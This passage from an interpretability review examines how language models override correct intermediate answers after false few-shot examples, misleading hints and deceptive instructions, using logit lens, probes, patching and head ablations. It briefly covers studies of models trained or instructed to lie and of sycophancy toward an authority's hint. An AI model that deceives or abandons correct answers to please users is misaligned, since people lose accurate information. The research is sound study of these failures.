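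Erasure can also be partial. Suppose that the first number varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, around averages of 2 and −2. A probe then has an AUROC of 0.998. If layer 2 removes 90% of the signal and leaves the standard deviation at 1, the averages become 0.2 and −0.2 and the AUROC drops to 0.61. The AUROC also drops to 0.61 if layer 2 keeps the whole signal but adds enough unrelated variation along the same direction to raise the standard deviation to 10. The AUROC of a linear probe on that number therefore can't show whether layer 2 removed the signal or added noise.

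A model may also store several copies of the same information. If layer 1 had written (2, 0, 2), cancelling the first number would leave the third intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested this in two small models by removing up to 256 directions that carried the answer to a simple task. Probes trained after the removal fell to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 cases.

The "no readout" in the definition of "erased" is too strong if taken literally. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token, so a readout of unlimited flexibility could in principle work out the prompt from that state and look up the answer. A trained model would almost never reach the perfect cancellation that layer 2 performs in the example.

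A claim that information was erased should therefore specify which kind of readout failed. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to stop reporting one feature of their input. When the training could also change the networks' internal representation, a linear probe's AUROC for the feature fell from 0.87 to 0.51, but more flexible probes still detected the feature.

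A hidden state may still contain the answer even when several readouts fail to find it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of model and task. In five of them, the logit lens, the tuned lens and a two-layer probe all failed to find the answer in a state that could still steer the output towards it.

### Old probes, new probes and misleading hints

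A probe trained on a model's original encoding of the truth gives the same result whether later layers erase the truth or re-encode it, yet researchers have taken that result as evidence of erasure. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models four-option medical questions with a hint, attributed to a physician, that named a wrong answer. They trained linear and non-linear probes on states from prompts without the hint and applied them to states from prompts with it. On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Joswin and colleagues concluded that the model had erased the correct answer, because a non-linear probe should still have found it in a different encoding.

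That doesn't follow, because the non-linear probe wasn't trained on hinted states either. In the re-encoded version of the example, no function of the first number can separate the prompts after layer 2, but the third number separates them perfectly. The 5% also has a simpler explanation. A probe trained at the last token may have learned to detect which letter the model is about to output, and it would then almost always be wrong on questions selected because the model switched to the wrong letter.

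Training a new probe on hinted states won't recover the truth if the hint is always wrong. Suppose that in the erased version the user always names the wrong city, so layer 3 pushes towards Sydney on the capital prompt and towards Canberra on the largest-city prompt. The final states are (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). A new probe separates them perfectly, but it reads only the hint. Adding prompts with correct hints shows this, because the capital prompt with a hint of Canberra ends at (3, 0, 0), just as the largest-city prompt does with the same hint.

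*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much a probe's score depends on the data it was trained on. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, stated in the prompt, truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". In the final layer, a probe trained only on ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. A new probe can also score lower than an old one. For one variant of the prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a new probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.080 and an old one scored 0.986.

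Real models probably re-encode information gradually. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned-lens correction learned for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance, so a probe is most likely to fail when it is applied far from the layer it was trained on.

### Outvoted answers and answers that never formed

In the outvoted version, even the final logits contain the truth. Canberra's logit is 2 for the capital prompt and −2 for the largest-city prompt, while Sydney's is 3 for both. Checking whether Canberra's logit is positive would give the right answer each time, but choosing the larger logit always gives Sydney. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a similar example to argue that a correct probe paired with a wrong output doesn't show that the output step discarded information.

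Outvoting also explains why ablating a probe's direction can fail to correct an answer. In the final state (2, 3, 0), setting the second number to zero removes the evidence for Sydney, so the answer becomes Canberra. The probe's direction is the first number, and setting that to zero removes the evidence for Canberra, so the answer stays Sydney. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar contrast in the language model Minerva-7B. Across 25 prompts on which the model suppressed the true token, removing the false token's direction restored the true token in 11, and removing the probe's direction restored it in none.

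A successful probe can't show that the correct answer formed and was then outvoted, because probes also succeed when the answer never formed. The two cases can be distinguished by checking whether the lens ever favours the correct token and whether the answer returns when a patch removes the late push. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False". The probes succeeded from the middle layers whether or not the instructions told the model to lie, and the paper concluded that the factual signal survives and later layers push the opposite token ahead. That conclusion also requires a layer at which the correct token leads, because a probe that predicts a coming lie shows only that the state already determines the output.

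Answers that never form may be common early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that Pythia-6.9B's states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output matrix expressed it. Output matrices from intermediate points in training didn't express it any sooner. Garcia's counting probes recovered numbers that the lens usually missed, which looks like a similar case in a fully trained model.

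The patching test helps to rule out a similar-looking case. Suppose that, without the user's remark, layer 3 would read the third number and add (2, 0, 0) for the capital prompt. The lens would show nothing at layers 1 and 2, as in the never-formed version, but the model would answer Canberra without the remark. In this case the remark prevented the answer from forming, and patching layer 3 alone would restore it.

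Testing a probe only on the model's errors can make any of these cases look more impressive than it is. In the example, the model errs only on the capital prompt, so a "readout" that always returns Canberra scores 100% on errors. With two options, a probe can get the same score by always picking the option the model didn't choose. This shortcut is much weaker when there are many options. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe found the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that a model got wrong in one setting, 37 times the rate of guessing. That is good evidence that the state held the value, but it doesn't show whether an earlier layer favoured it.

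### A lens that always prefers one label

The hardest case to recognise has no truth signal. Suppose layer 1 writes (2, 0, 0) for both prompts, layer 2 writes nothing, and layer 3 adds (0, 3, 0) as before. The model then leans towards Canberra after layer 2 and towards Sydney after layer 3, whatever the question.

| Version | Lens gap for the capital prompt, layers 1, 2, 3 | Lens gap for the largest-city prompt, layers 1, 2, 3 | New probe at any layer |
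|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, −5 | Works |
| Constant lean | +2, +2, −1 | +2, +2, −1 | Fails |

On the capital prompt, the lens gives the same numbers in both versions, and removing layer 3's push by patching restores Canberra in both. A study that looks only at questions the model finally gets wrong would collect capital prompts and find the correct answer at layer 2 every time. The largest-city prompt reveals the mistake, because the lens is wrong at layer 2 and right at the end. Over both prompts, the lens scores 50% at every layer. Real models show such leans too, as Gupta and colleagues found with Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment task.

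The simplest protection is to balance the labels and score every item, not only the errors. Calibrated accuracy, which Halawi and colleagues compute from each label's median probability, also helps. Under the constant lean, neither prompt differs from the median, so the score is no better than chance. In the outvoted version, the final gaps are −1 and −5. Canberra is above its median for the capital prompt and Sydney is above its own for the other, so calibrated accuracy is 100% at the last layer, although the model answers correctly only half the time. Calibration removes a misleading lean, but it also removes any push that is the same for every question, including one that turns correct answers into wrong ones.

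## Overthinking: correct intermediate answers lost after false examples

Prompts full of wrongly labelled examples are convenient for studying overrides because the researcher knows the right answer and controls what pushes the model away from it. Halawi and colleagues gave language models up to 40 such examples and used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer. They found that the answers were often more accurate partway through the network than at the end. They call this *overthinking*, a term from earlier work on networks that can stop before their last layer.

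### Examples with shifted labels

The experiment covers 14 text classification datasets on sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. It also includes a toy dataset, Unnatural, in which the model sorts objects into "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". To make a false prompt, the researchers replaced each class's label with another class's label, using the same replacements throughout the prompt. With only two classes, this means swapping the two labels. In Unnatural, a false prompt might contain "onions: sport" and "hockey: animal" and end with "horse:". The correct answer is "animal", but a model that imitates the pattern will answer "plant/vegetable".

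For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, each with new examples and a new label swap. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 40, or from 0 to 20 for GPT2-XL, which can't process such long prompts. They tested 11 models from 2019 to 2023: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned versions of these three, four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B.

With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones. On most datasets, the gap grew with the number of examples. On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label that fit the false pattern twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so it was imitating the examples and not just making random errors.

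The gap was smaller with milder corruption. It was 15 points when each example had a random label and 12 points when half of the examples had correct labels.

### Calibrated accuracy

Label bias can hide these effects in raw accuracy. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, Halawi and colleagues show that one model tends to give "True" a higher probability than "False" for both kinds of pair. They therefore report calibrated accuracy, under which an answer to a two-label task is correct if the true label's probability is above that label's median probability over the dataset.

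Here is an invented example with four reviews, in which "positive" and "negative" are the only possible answers:

| Review | Probability of "positive" after correct examples | Probability of "positive" after false examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good review A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Good review B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bad review C | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bad review D | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The model outputs "positive" every time, so its raw accuracy is 50% in both columns. The median is 0.75 in both. After correct examples, both good reviews are above the median and both bad ones are below it, so calibrated accuracy is 100%. After false examples, the good reviews are below the median and the bad ones above it, so calibrated accuracy is 0%. Calibration removes the bias towards "positive" but not the effect of the false examples, because they push good and bad reviews in opposite directions.

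With k labels, a prediction counts as correct when the true label's probability exceeds the (k − 1)/k quantile of the probabilities that label receives. In AG News, which has four topics, the probability of "Sports" for a sports article must be in the top quarter of the probabilities that "Sports" receives. Guessing scores 1/k. Six of the 14 datasets have two labels and the rest have between three and 14, so guessing would average roughly 37%.

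Calibrated accuracy measures how well a layer sorts a whole dataset, not how many questions the model would answer correctly for a user. The researchers also scored GPT-J without calibration. The early layers were much noisier and did no better than guessing on some datasets, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

### The critical layer

After correct examples, accuracy tends to rise with depth. After false examples, it follows nearly the same curve through the early layers, then falls. To mark where the two curves diverge, Halawi and colleagues define the *critical layer* as the first layer at which the gap between them reaches half its final value.

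In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the curves diverge between layers 13 and 14, at a relative depth of just under 0.5, on all but two datasets. The critical layer is layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (relative depth 0.28), layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B (0.41 to 0.53) and layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX (0.23 to 0.30). The critical layer is more consistent across datasets within one model than it is between models.

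The rule would return a critical layer even if the two curves drifted apart slowly, so the evidence for a sharp break has to come from the curves themselves. It is also unclear what happens at that depth. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model encodes whether each example is correct only after the critical layer, so only later attention heads can use this information. But their appendix shows that the gap between the curves opens as the models begin to put probability on the valid labels. The critical layer may therefore partly mark the depth at which a model settles on the format of its answer.

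The pattern also depends on the wording of the prompt. In tests of 15 prompt formats on SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy after false examples rose and then fell across the layers for ten formats but not for four others. The remaining format gave poor results even with correct examples.

### Removing the late layers

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to skip the late layers of three models and averaged calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets. The last column below shows the recovery ratio calculated from their figures. Both reference runs use the full model, with correct examples in the clean run and false examples in the corrupted one.

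| Model | Layers kept | False examples: full model | False examples: late layers removed | Correct examples: full model | Correct examples: late layers removed | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 37% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 22% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% | 5% |

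For GPT-J, the calculation is (47.72 − 37.42) / (65.54 − 37.42) = 10.30 / 28.12 = 0.37. After false examples, the full model does about as well as guessing, and removing 12 layers recovers a little over a third of the performance lost to the false labels. When the examples are correct, removing those layers lowers performance by 1.5 points.

GPT-NeoX gains only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points the researchers report for each accuracy. That estimate may be too large, since it is roughly the error for 1,000 prompts from a single dataset, and the error of an average over 14 datasets should be nearer 0.4. With an error of 0.4, GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points would be convincing, but GPT-NeoX's gain would still be in doubt.

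The cut in GPT-NeoX may come too late to reduce the gap between correct and false examples much. The gap is still 16.1 points with the layers after 32 removed, compared with 16.5 in the full model. In GPT-J, by contrast, it grows from 16.3 points at layer 16 to 28.1 by the end.

The researchers also removed only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks of the late layers. In GPT-J, accuracy after false examples was 47.6% without the late heads and 38.0% without the late MLP blocks. Late attention accounts for nearly the whole effect in that model, which is consistent with the damage coming from heads that attend to the false labels. In GPT-NeoX, neither removal helped.

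Halawi and colleagues show averages for the other eight models only as curves, but they also count the tasks on which stopping early beat the full model after false examples. These counts cover 16 tasks because they include Unnatural and a version of SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B".

| Model | Exit after layer | Relative depth | Tasks won, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 16 |
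| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 0.57 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 of 44 | 0.61 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 of 48 | 0.75 | 13 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 of 48 | 0.15 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 of 24 | 0.58 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 of 32 | 0.16 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 of 36 | 0.44 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 of 44 | 0.73 | 11 |

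The researchers conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning changes overthinking much. They also argue that it isn't a sign of undertraining, since Llama-2-7B had far more training data for its size than the older models and still overthinks on every task.

The lower half of the table is weak evidence, though. If each task were a coin flip, 11 or more wins out of 16 would happen about one time in ten. The exit layer also differs between models, probably because the researchers chose it after seeing the curves.

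An intermediate layer can also beat the full model without having a correct answer. After false examples, the final output can score below chance, since a model that imitates the examples perfectly gets everything wrong. A layer that only guesses at random would then score higher. This may be the case for layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 7 of the instruction-tuned GPT2-XL, which come well before the depth at which the lens usually gives sensible readings. To count as an override, the intermediate answer has to beat both guessing and the final output. GPT-J's intermediate answers do beat guessing on average, with 47.7% against roughly 37%.

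### Are the false labels just a new convention?

A natural objection is that the model makes no mistake. If every good review in the prompt has the label "Negative", perhaps the prompt defines "Negative" to mean good, and a model that follows this definition has understood the task. The late layers would then be learning new meanings for the labels, and no correct answer would be lost.

Halawi and colleagues tested this on SST-2 by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". If the model were only learning an arbitrary mapping from reviews to labels, the lens should show the same curves for both sets. After false examples, intermediate layers did better than the final layer with either set, but they beat guessing only with "Positive" and "Negative". This would be expected if the intermediate answer depends on what "Positive" means, since "A" and "B" have no prior link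 to good or bad reviews.

I think this answers half of the objection. It shows that the intermediate layers rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels, at least on one dataset. It doesn't rule out that the late layers are just learning the code, because they lower accuracy in both versions.

The results for random labels are more helpful here because those labels follow no consistent code. But they lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and stopping at an earlier layer still beat running the full model.

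A newer model's behaviour also fits poorly with code-learning. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with systematically wrong labels on eight classification tasks. Average accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 79.3% after correct examples and 69.5% with no examples. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.5% after correct examples to 47.4%. A model that had learned the reversed code would score close to 0%, and one that had ignored it would stay above 90%. The study measured only outputs, so it can't show in which layer the tendency to follow the wrong labels interacts with the tendency to answer correctly.

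### Overthinking with correct examples

Halawi and colleagues also report some overthinking when all the examples are correct. They write that removing late layers or late attention gave GPT2-XL a net benefit, and that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets across all their models. They suggest that the text prediction a model learns in pre-training may not quite match what few-shot classification requires.

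The averages give this claim little support. After correct examples, the full GPT2-XL scored 54.2%, compared with 54.1% without its late heads and 53.7% without its late layers. GPT-NeoX gained half a point without its late layers, again within the error. Both the claim and the averages could be right if most datasets improved slightly while a few got much worse. The effect is still far smaller than the one after false examples.

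### Replications

The original experiment left out BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens works poorly. Belrose and colleagues, whose team included Halawi and Steinhardt, repeated it with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. They show results for SICK, a three-label inference dataset. After false examples, calibrated accuracy in all three models peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance level (0.33).

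The peak is thus only about 7 to 12 points above guessing, but the tuned lens can't have learned the task from the researchers, because it is trained on ordinary text without correct labels. Its reading may therefore show how the model would usually continue from that state, which is one reasonable meaning of "the model's intermediate answer".

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a model stop early when its examples might be harmful. In *Safe and Efficient In-Context Learning via Risk Control*, they looked for overthinking in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a *LayerSkip* version of each, which had extra training to make its intermediate layers more useful. They report overthinking on all eight tasks they tested, most of them from the original study.

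Two features of the design limit what this adds. The plots that cover all eight tasks come from the LayerSkip version of Llama-3-8B. Its developers trained it to answer from intermediate layers, so it is a poor guide to models without that training. Wynn and colleagues also replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone", because they suspected that the models had memorised the datasets. When the prompt has no examples, its instruction explains what each word stands for, for example that "stone" stands for sports. A correct answer then depends on following this instruction, whereas in the original experiment it depended on knowing what the label words mean.

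They also found that the early layers often made confident but wrong predictions, so they allowed the model to stop only in the second half of its 32 layers.

### Tests on more recent models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a related experiment on six base models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". All eight examples in the prompt are labeled "cat", and the test items all describe dogs. Accuracy was at most 12% in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the example labels were balanced.

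The logit lens seems to show correct answers being overridden in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Accuracy was close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 but 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it.

The balanced prompts cast doubt on this conclusion. They also gave nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 but only 49% at the end, although nothing in them was misleading. Since every test item is a dog and the scores are uncalibrated, a middle layer that favours "dog" for any description would also score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for bias in the lens because both use the same lens and target word, but a bias shared by both conditions would produce 100% in both. Running the lens on cat descriptions as well, with "dog" as the repeated label, would show whether the middle layers distinguish cats from dogs or favour "dog" regardless.

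Liu's patching results are stronger, but they support a different claim. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a balanced run into the all-"cat" run raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the balanced run's 0.443. In Llama-3.2-1B, copying five layers' outputs recovered 89% of the gap. This shows that attention in those layers carries the influence of the examples, but not that the correct answer was present beforehand. Three of the five Llama layers (7, 9 and 10) also come before the supposed override.

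False examples still mislead the strongest models. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,500 items in which several examples follow the same false rule from physics, history or another field, and the question asks for the real answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6% of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 12.9% and 81.9%. Size didn't help among the Qwen3 base models. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on ordinary few-shot tasks rose by 27 points, but the share of true answers, among those that matched either the true or the false rule, fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

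These items are harder to judge than film reviews because the model has to work out from hints in the prompt that the rule is, for example, somebody's private theory. Li and colleagues did not measure accuracy layer by layer, but they searched Qwen3-4B for MLP neurons that the examples activate and that favour the false answer. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers, 33 to 35. The search covered only layer 24 onwards, so it can't rule out a role for earlier layers. Replacing the activity of the top 50 neurons with their activity in a prompt without examples changed the margin between the true and false answers by only 0.07. Random sets of neurons changed it by almost nothing, so the effect seems real but explains very little of the behaviour.

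### Which kind of overwriting fits

Halawi and colleagues balanced the labels, scored every item and calibrated the results, so their original experiment rules out a constant bias toward one label more convincingly than most experiments do.

For GPT-J, accuracy after false examples is 10.3 points higher at layer 16 than in the output, so at least 10.3% of the prompts must have had a correct answer at layer 16 (by the calibrated measure) and a wrong one in the output. The share is higher if some answers changed from wrong to correct.

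But the gap between correct and false examples was already 16.3 points at layer 16, more than half of its final size, so the late layers can't have caused that part. The correct answer may have formed and disappeared before layer 16, or the false examples may have interfered with how the model read the question, so that the correct answer never formed. Layer-by-layer accuracy is an average over prompts, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. It would help to know whether any earlier layer favoured the correct answer on each prompt.

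When the late layers turn a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one, they may either erase the correct answer from the hidden state or leave it there and add a stronger signal for the false label. Stopping early restores the correct answer in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. The second explanation seems more likely to me. Erasure would require the late layers to write the opposite of the correct answer for each question, while adding a stronger signal requires only that attention heads copy a false label from the prompt, and Halawi and colleagues found late heads that favour the false label over the correct one. A direct test would train a new probe on the final layer's states, using prompts with correct, false and random labels together, and check whether it still recovers the true class.

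## Attention heads that copy false answers from the prompt

Because late attention causes nearly all of the late layers' damage in GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues looked for the individual heads responsible. They suspected that some late heads work like induction heads but match by class instead of by exact token. If the question is about a beet, such a head would copy the label given to other vegetables in the prompt, even if that label is wrong. They call these heads *false induction heads*.

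### Three properties and a score

A false induction head has three properties:

- It is *label-attending*: most of its attention goes to the labels of the earlier examples.
- It is *class-sensitive*: among those labels, it prefers the ones that follow inputs of the same class as the current input.
- It is *label-promoting*: it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

Nothing about the head itself is false. After correct examples, a head with these properties would copy the correct label.

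The *prefix-matching score* combines the two properties that concern attention. For a task with K labels,

score = (attention to the labels of same-class examples) − (attention to the labels of other examples) / (K − 1)

This invented prompt is for Unnatural, a sorting task with three labels. The false examples label plants "sport", sports "animal" and animals "plant/vegetable", and the model has to classify "beet". The table shows how much attention three imaginary heads give each label from the end of the prompt.

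| Example in the prompt | Same class as "beet"? | Label-attending only | Class-sensitive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| onions: sport | Yes | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| hockey: animal | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| dog: plant/vegetable | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| carrot: sport | Yes | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| tennis: animal | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| cat: plant/vegetable | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | **0.30 − 0.60/2 = 0** | **0.08 − 0 = 0.08** | **0.70 − 0.16/2 = 0.62** |

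Because of the division by K − 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels scores zero. The head that is only class-sensitive scores low because it attends mostly to other tokens, such as the words "onions" and "carrot".

Halawi and colleagues averaged the score over many false prompts from Unnatural for every head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In all three models, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer. This fits the hypothesis, but heads that match similar inputs would probably appear at that depth even if they did no harm, because a head can match a beet with an onion only after earlier layers have computed what both words mean.

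### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To test whether the heads cause the errors, the researchers set the outputs of the five highest-scoring GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, on average over 14 datasets, and accuracy after correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The five heads were chosen using only the Unnatural dataset, so the effect on film reviews and news articles can't result from choosing heads that happened to suit those datasets.

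The average hides large differences between datasets. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies that Halawi and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Gap in the full model (points) | Gap closed by removing the five heads | Gap closed by removing random heads | Change in accuracy after correct examples | Change in accuracy after false examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 53.1 | 55% | −8% | +5.9 | +34.8 |
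| Financial Phrasebank (financial news) | 40.2 | 33% | 6% | +2.3 | +15.4 |
| SICK (inference) | 36.6 | 15% | −3% | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 8.2 | 62% | 23% | −5.7 | −0.6 |
| RTE (inference) | 6.2 | 95% | 5% | +1.9 | +7.8 |

On SST-2, removing the heads doubled accuracy after false examples. The second-highest percentage in the table, on MRPC, is misleading because accuracy after false examples didn't improve. The gap between accuracy after correct examples and after false ones shrank only because the model got worse after correct examples. On RTE, removing the heads closed nearly the whole gap, but the gap was only 6 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

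The headline figure averages percentages, so it gives RTE as much weight as SST-2. Counted in accuracy points, the five heads account for about 9 of the 28 points in GPT-J's average gap, or 32%. Removing every attention head after layer 16 closes 11 points, or 40%. The five heads therefore have most of the effect of all the late heads combined, which I find more impressive than the headline figure. The remaining 60% of the gap was already present by layer 16 or comes from other components.

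Removing the five heads helped less when the corruption was milder. It closed 31% of the gap when the examples had random labels and 15% when half of the labels were correct, and in the latter case the gap grew on several datasets. The choice of five is also somewhat arbitrary. On Unnatural, removing 15, 35 or 75 of the highest-scoring heads improved accuracy further, so these heads seem to be the top of a continuous range rather than a separate class of component.

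### Do the heads promote the false label?

A head's prefix-matching score measures where it attends but not how its output affects the model's prediction, so Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. They subtracted the amount the head adds to the correct label's logit from the amount it adds to the false label's. On Unnatural, this difference averaged 6.5 logits for the five heads. For 100 random sets of five heads, it averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

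The difference is far too large to be chance, but the 6.5 shows the direction of a head's effect and overstates its size. The lens normalises each head's output before converting it to logits, which stretches a small vector to the standard size of a whole stream. A real rise of 6.5 in one label's logit relative to another would change the odds between them by a factor of about 665. The score is also a difference, so a head could score highly by lowering the correct label instead of raising the false one. The outvoted and erased cases should differ in this respect, so reporting the two logits separately would help to distinguish them.

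### What zeroing might do besides removing the copying

Zeroing a head's output can lower accuracy just by giving later layers a state that rarely occurs. Halawi and colleagues offer this as one reason why the ablation did not close the whole gap, and suggest replacing the output with its average instead. The random heads are an imperfect control because some may have outputs so small that removing them hardly changes the state. Heads matched for output size would be a better control.

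Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that copy single tokens and the heads that copy whole words by replacing their outputs with averages taken over 1,024 documents. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads left the model's ability to produce synonyms intact. In Pythia, the same removal also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. They suspect that the two kinds of copying are partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on about a tenth as much text as the other models. Most models in the false-example experiments belong to Pythia's generation, so their false induction heads may also have several functions.

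A more precise intervention blocks only the head's attention to the misleading text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) compares this with zeroing a head's output and with replacing it, for eight copying heads on prompts that contain useful and irrelevant passages. When a prompt contained both kinds of passage, blocking attention to them lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.026 to 0.145 across five models, so the copying heads helped slightly on balance even though half of the material was irrelevant. False examples are a harsher test because every label a head could copy is wrong.

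### Learning a false rule

A model can produce a false label without copying it from a similar example. It could work out the correct answer and then apply a shift inferred from the examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied this with examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where ordinary arithmetic gives 6 and the pattern gives 7. All six models tested learned the pattern to some extent, and Llama-3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. The main evaluation excluded prompts in which the expected answer appeared among the examples, so simple copying could not produce it.

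To find the components involved, Ye and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching that follows one connection at a time. They ran Gemma-2-9B on ordinary sums and on the shifted ones. Then they took one head's output from the ordinary run and fed it to a chosen target in the shifted run, such as the output logits or another head. If the answer moved back from 7 towards 6, the head had helped to carry the "+1" along that connection. They found three groups of heads, which they believe work together as follows:

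1. At the "=" of an example such as "1+1=", the model has already drafted the answer 2. It then meets a 3. *Previous-token heads* look back from the 3 to the "=" and record the mismatch.
2. At the final "=", *function induction heads* look at the answers in the examples, collect the recorded mismatch and write "+1" into the stream.
3. *Consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine this with the rest of the stream to settle the output.

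The idea that the model drafts the correct answer is a hypothesis, though the removal experiment supports it. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those the same heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the shifted task with 16 examples dropped from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. This method largely avoids the objection to zeroing, because each replacement is an output the head really produces on a similar prompt.

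The six heads contribute different pieces of the rule, as do three weaker ones that Ye and colleagues also examined. One raises the logit of x + 1, another lowers the logit of x − 1, a third raises the logits of all digits above x, and a fourth lowers the logit of x itself. The heads produce "+1" only when their effects are added together, so a search for heads that individually promote the false answer would miss some of them.

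The prefix-matching score would overlook function induction heads too. These heads attend to the answers of earlier examples in a regular pattern, whether or not those examples resemble the current question, like the "label-attending only" head in the table above, which scores zero. The false labels in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues also follow a consistent shift. Some of the remaining gap could come from heads that induce this shift, which Halawi and colleagues' method would not have found.

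One way to separate the two routes would be to ask the model about an animal after a prompt that contains only plants and sports, so that a false induction head would have no same-class label to copy. If the model still answered "plant/vegetable", it would have to be applying the rule.

The same heads also matter for tasks with valid examples. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs, Gemma did much worse at adding two instead of one, at shifting the letter in multiple-choice answers, at the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet) and at addition in base 8. "25+16=43" looks false but is correct in base 8, and a user who writes it may well want the model to follow that convention. Removing the heads that make a model follow false examples would also make it worse at such tasks.

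Gemma didn't learn base 8 properly, though. It seems to do ordinary addition and then sometimes adjust the digits. On sums that need no adjustment, it changed a digit in 7 of 100 cases. On sums that need one digit changed, it left both alone in 83 of 100 cases, and on sums that need both changed, it failed to change both in 84. Without the six heads, it never adjusted the digits.

One weakness of the evidence is that Ye and colleagues searched for the heads using four-example prompts, on which Gemma got only 33% of the shifted sums right. The three groups also don't fully account for the model's behaviour, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that one mechanism handles every kind of rule. They did find all three groups in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B too, though the signal for the consolidation heads was weaker in Mistral. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29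 to 31 of 32. The function vector heads that earlier work identified in the same model, which encode the task in ordinary few-shot prompts, all come before layer 20. This is consistent with the model first computing the usual answer and late heads then modifying it. Ye and colleagues speculate that models may adapt to a user's stated beliefs in a similar way.

### When every example has the same label

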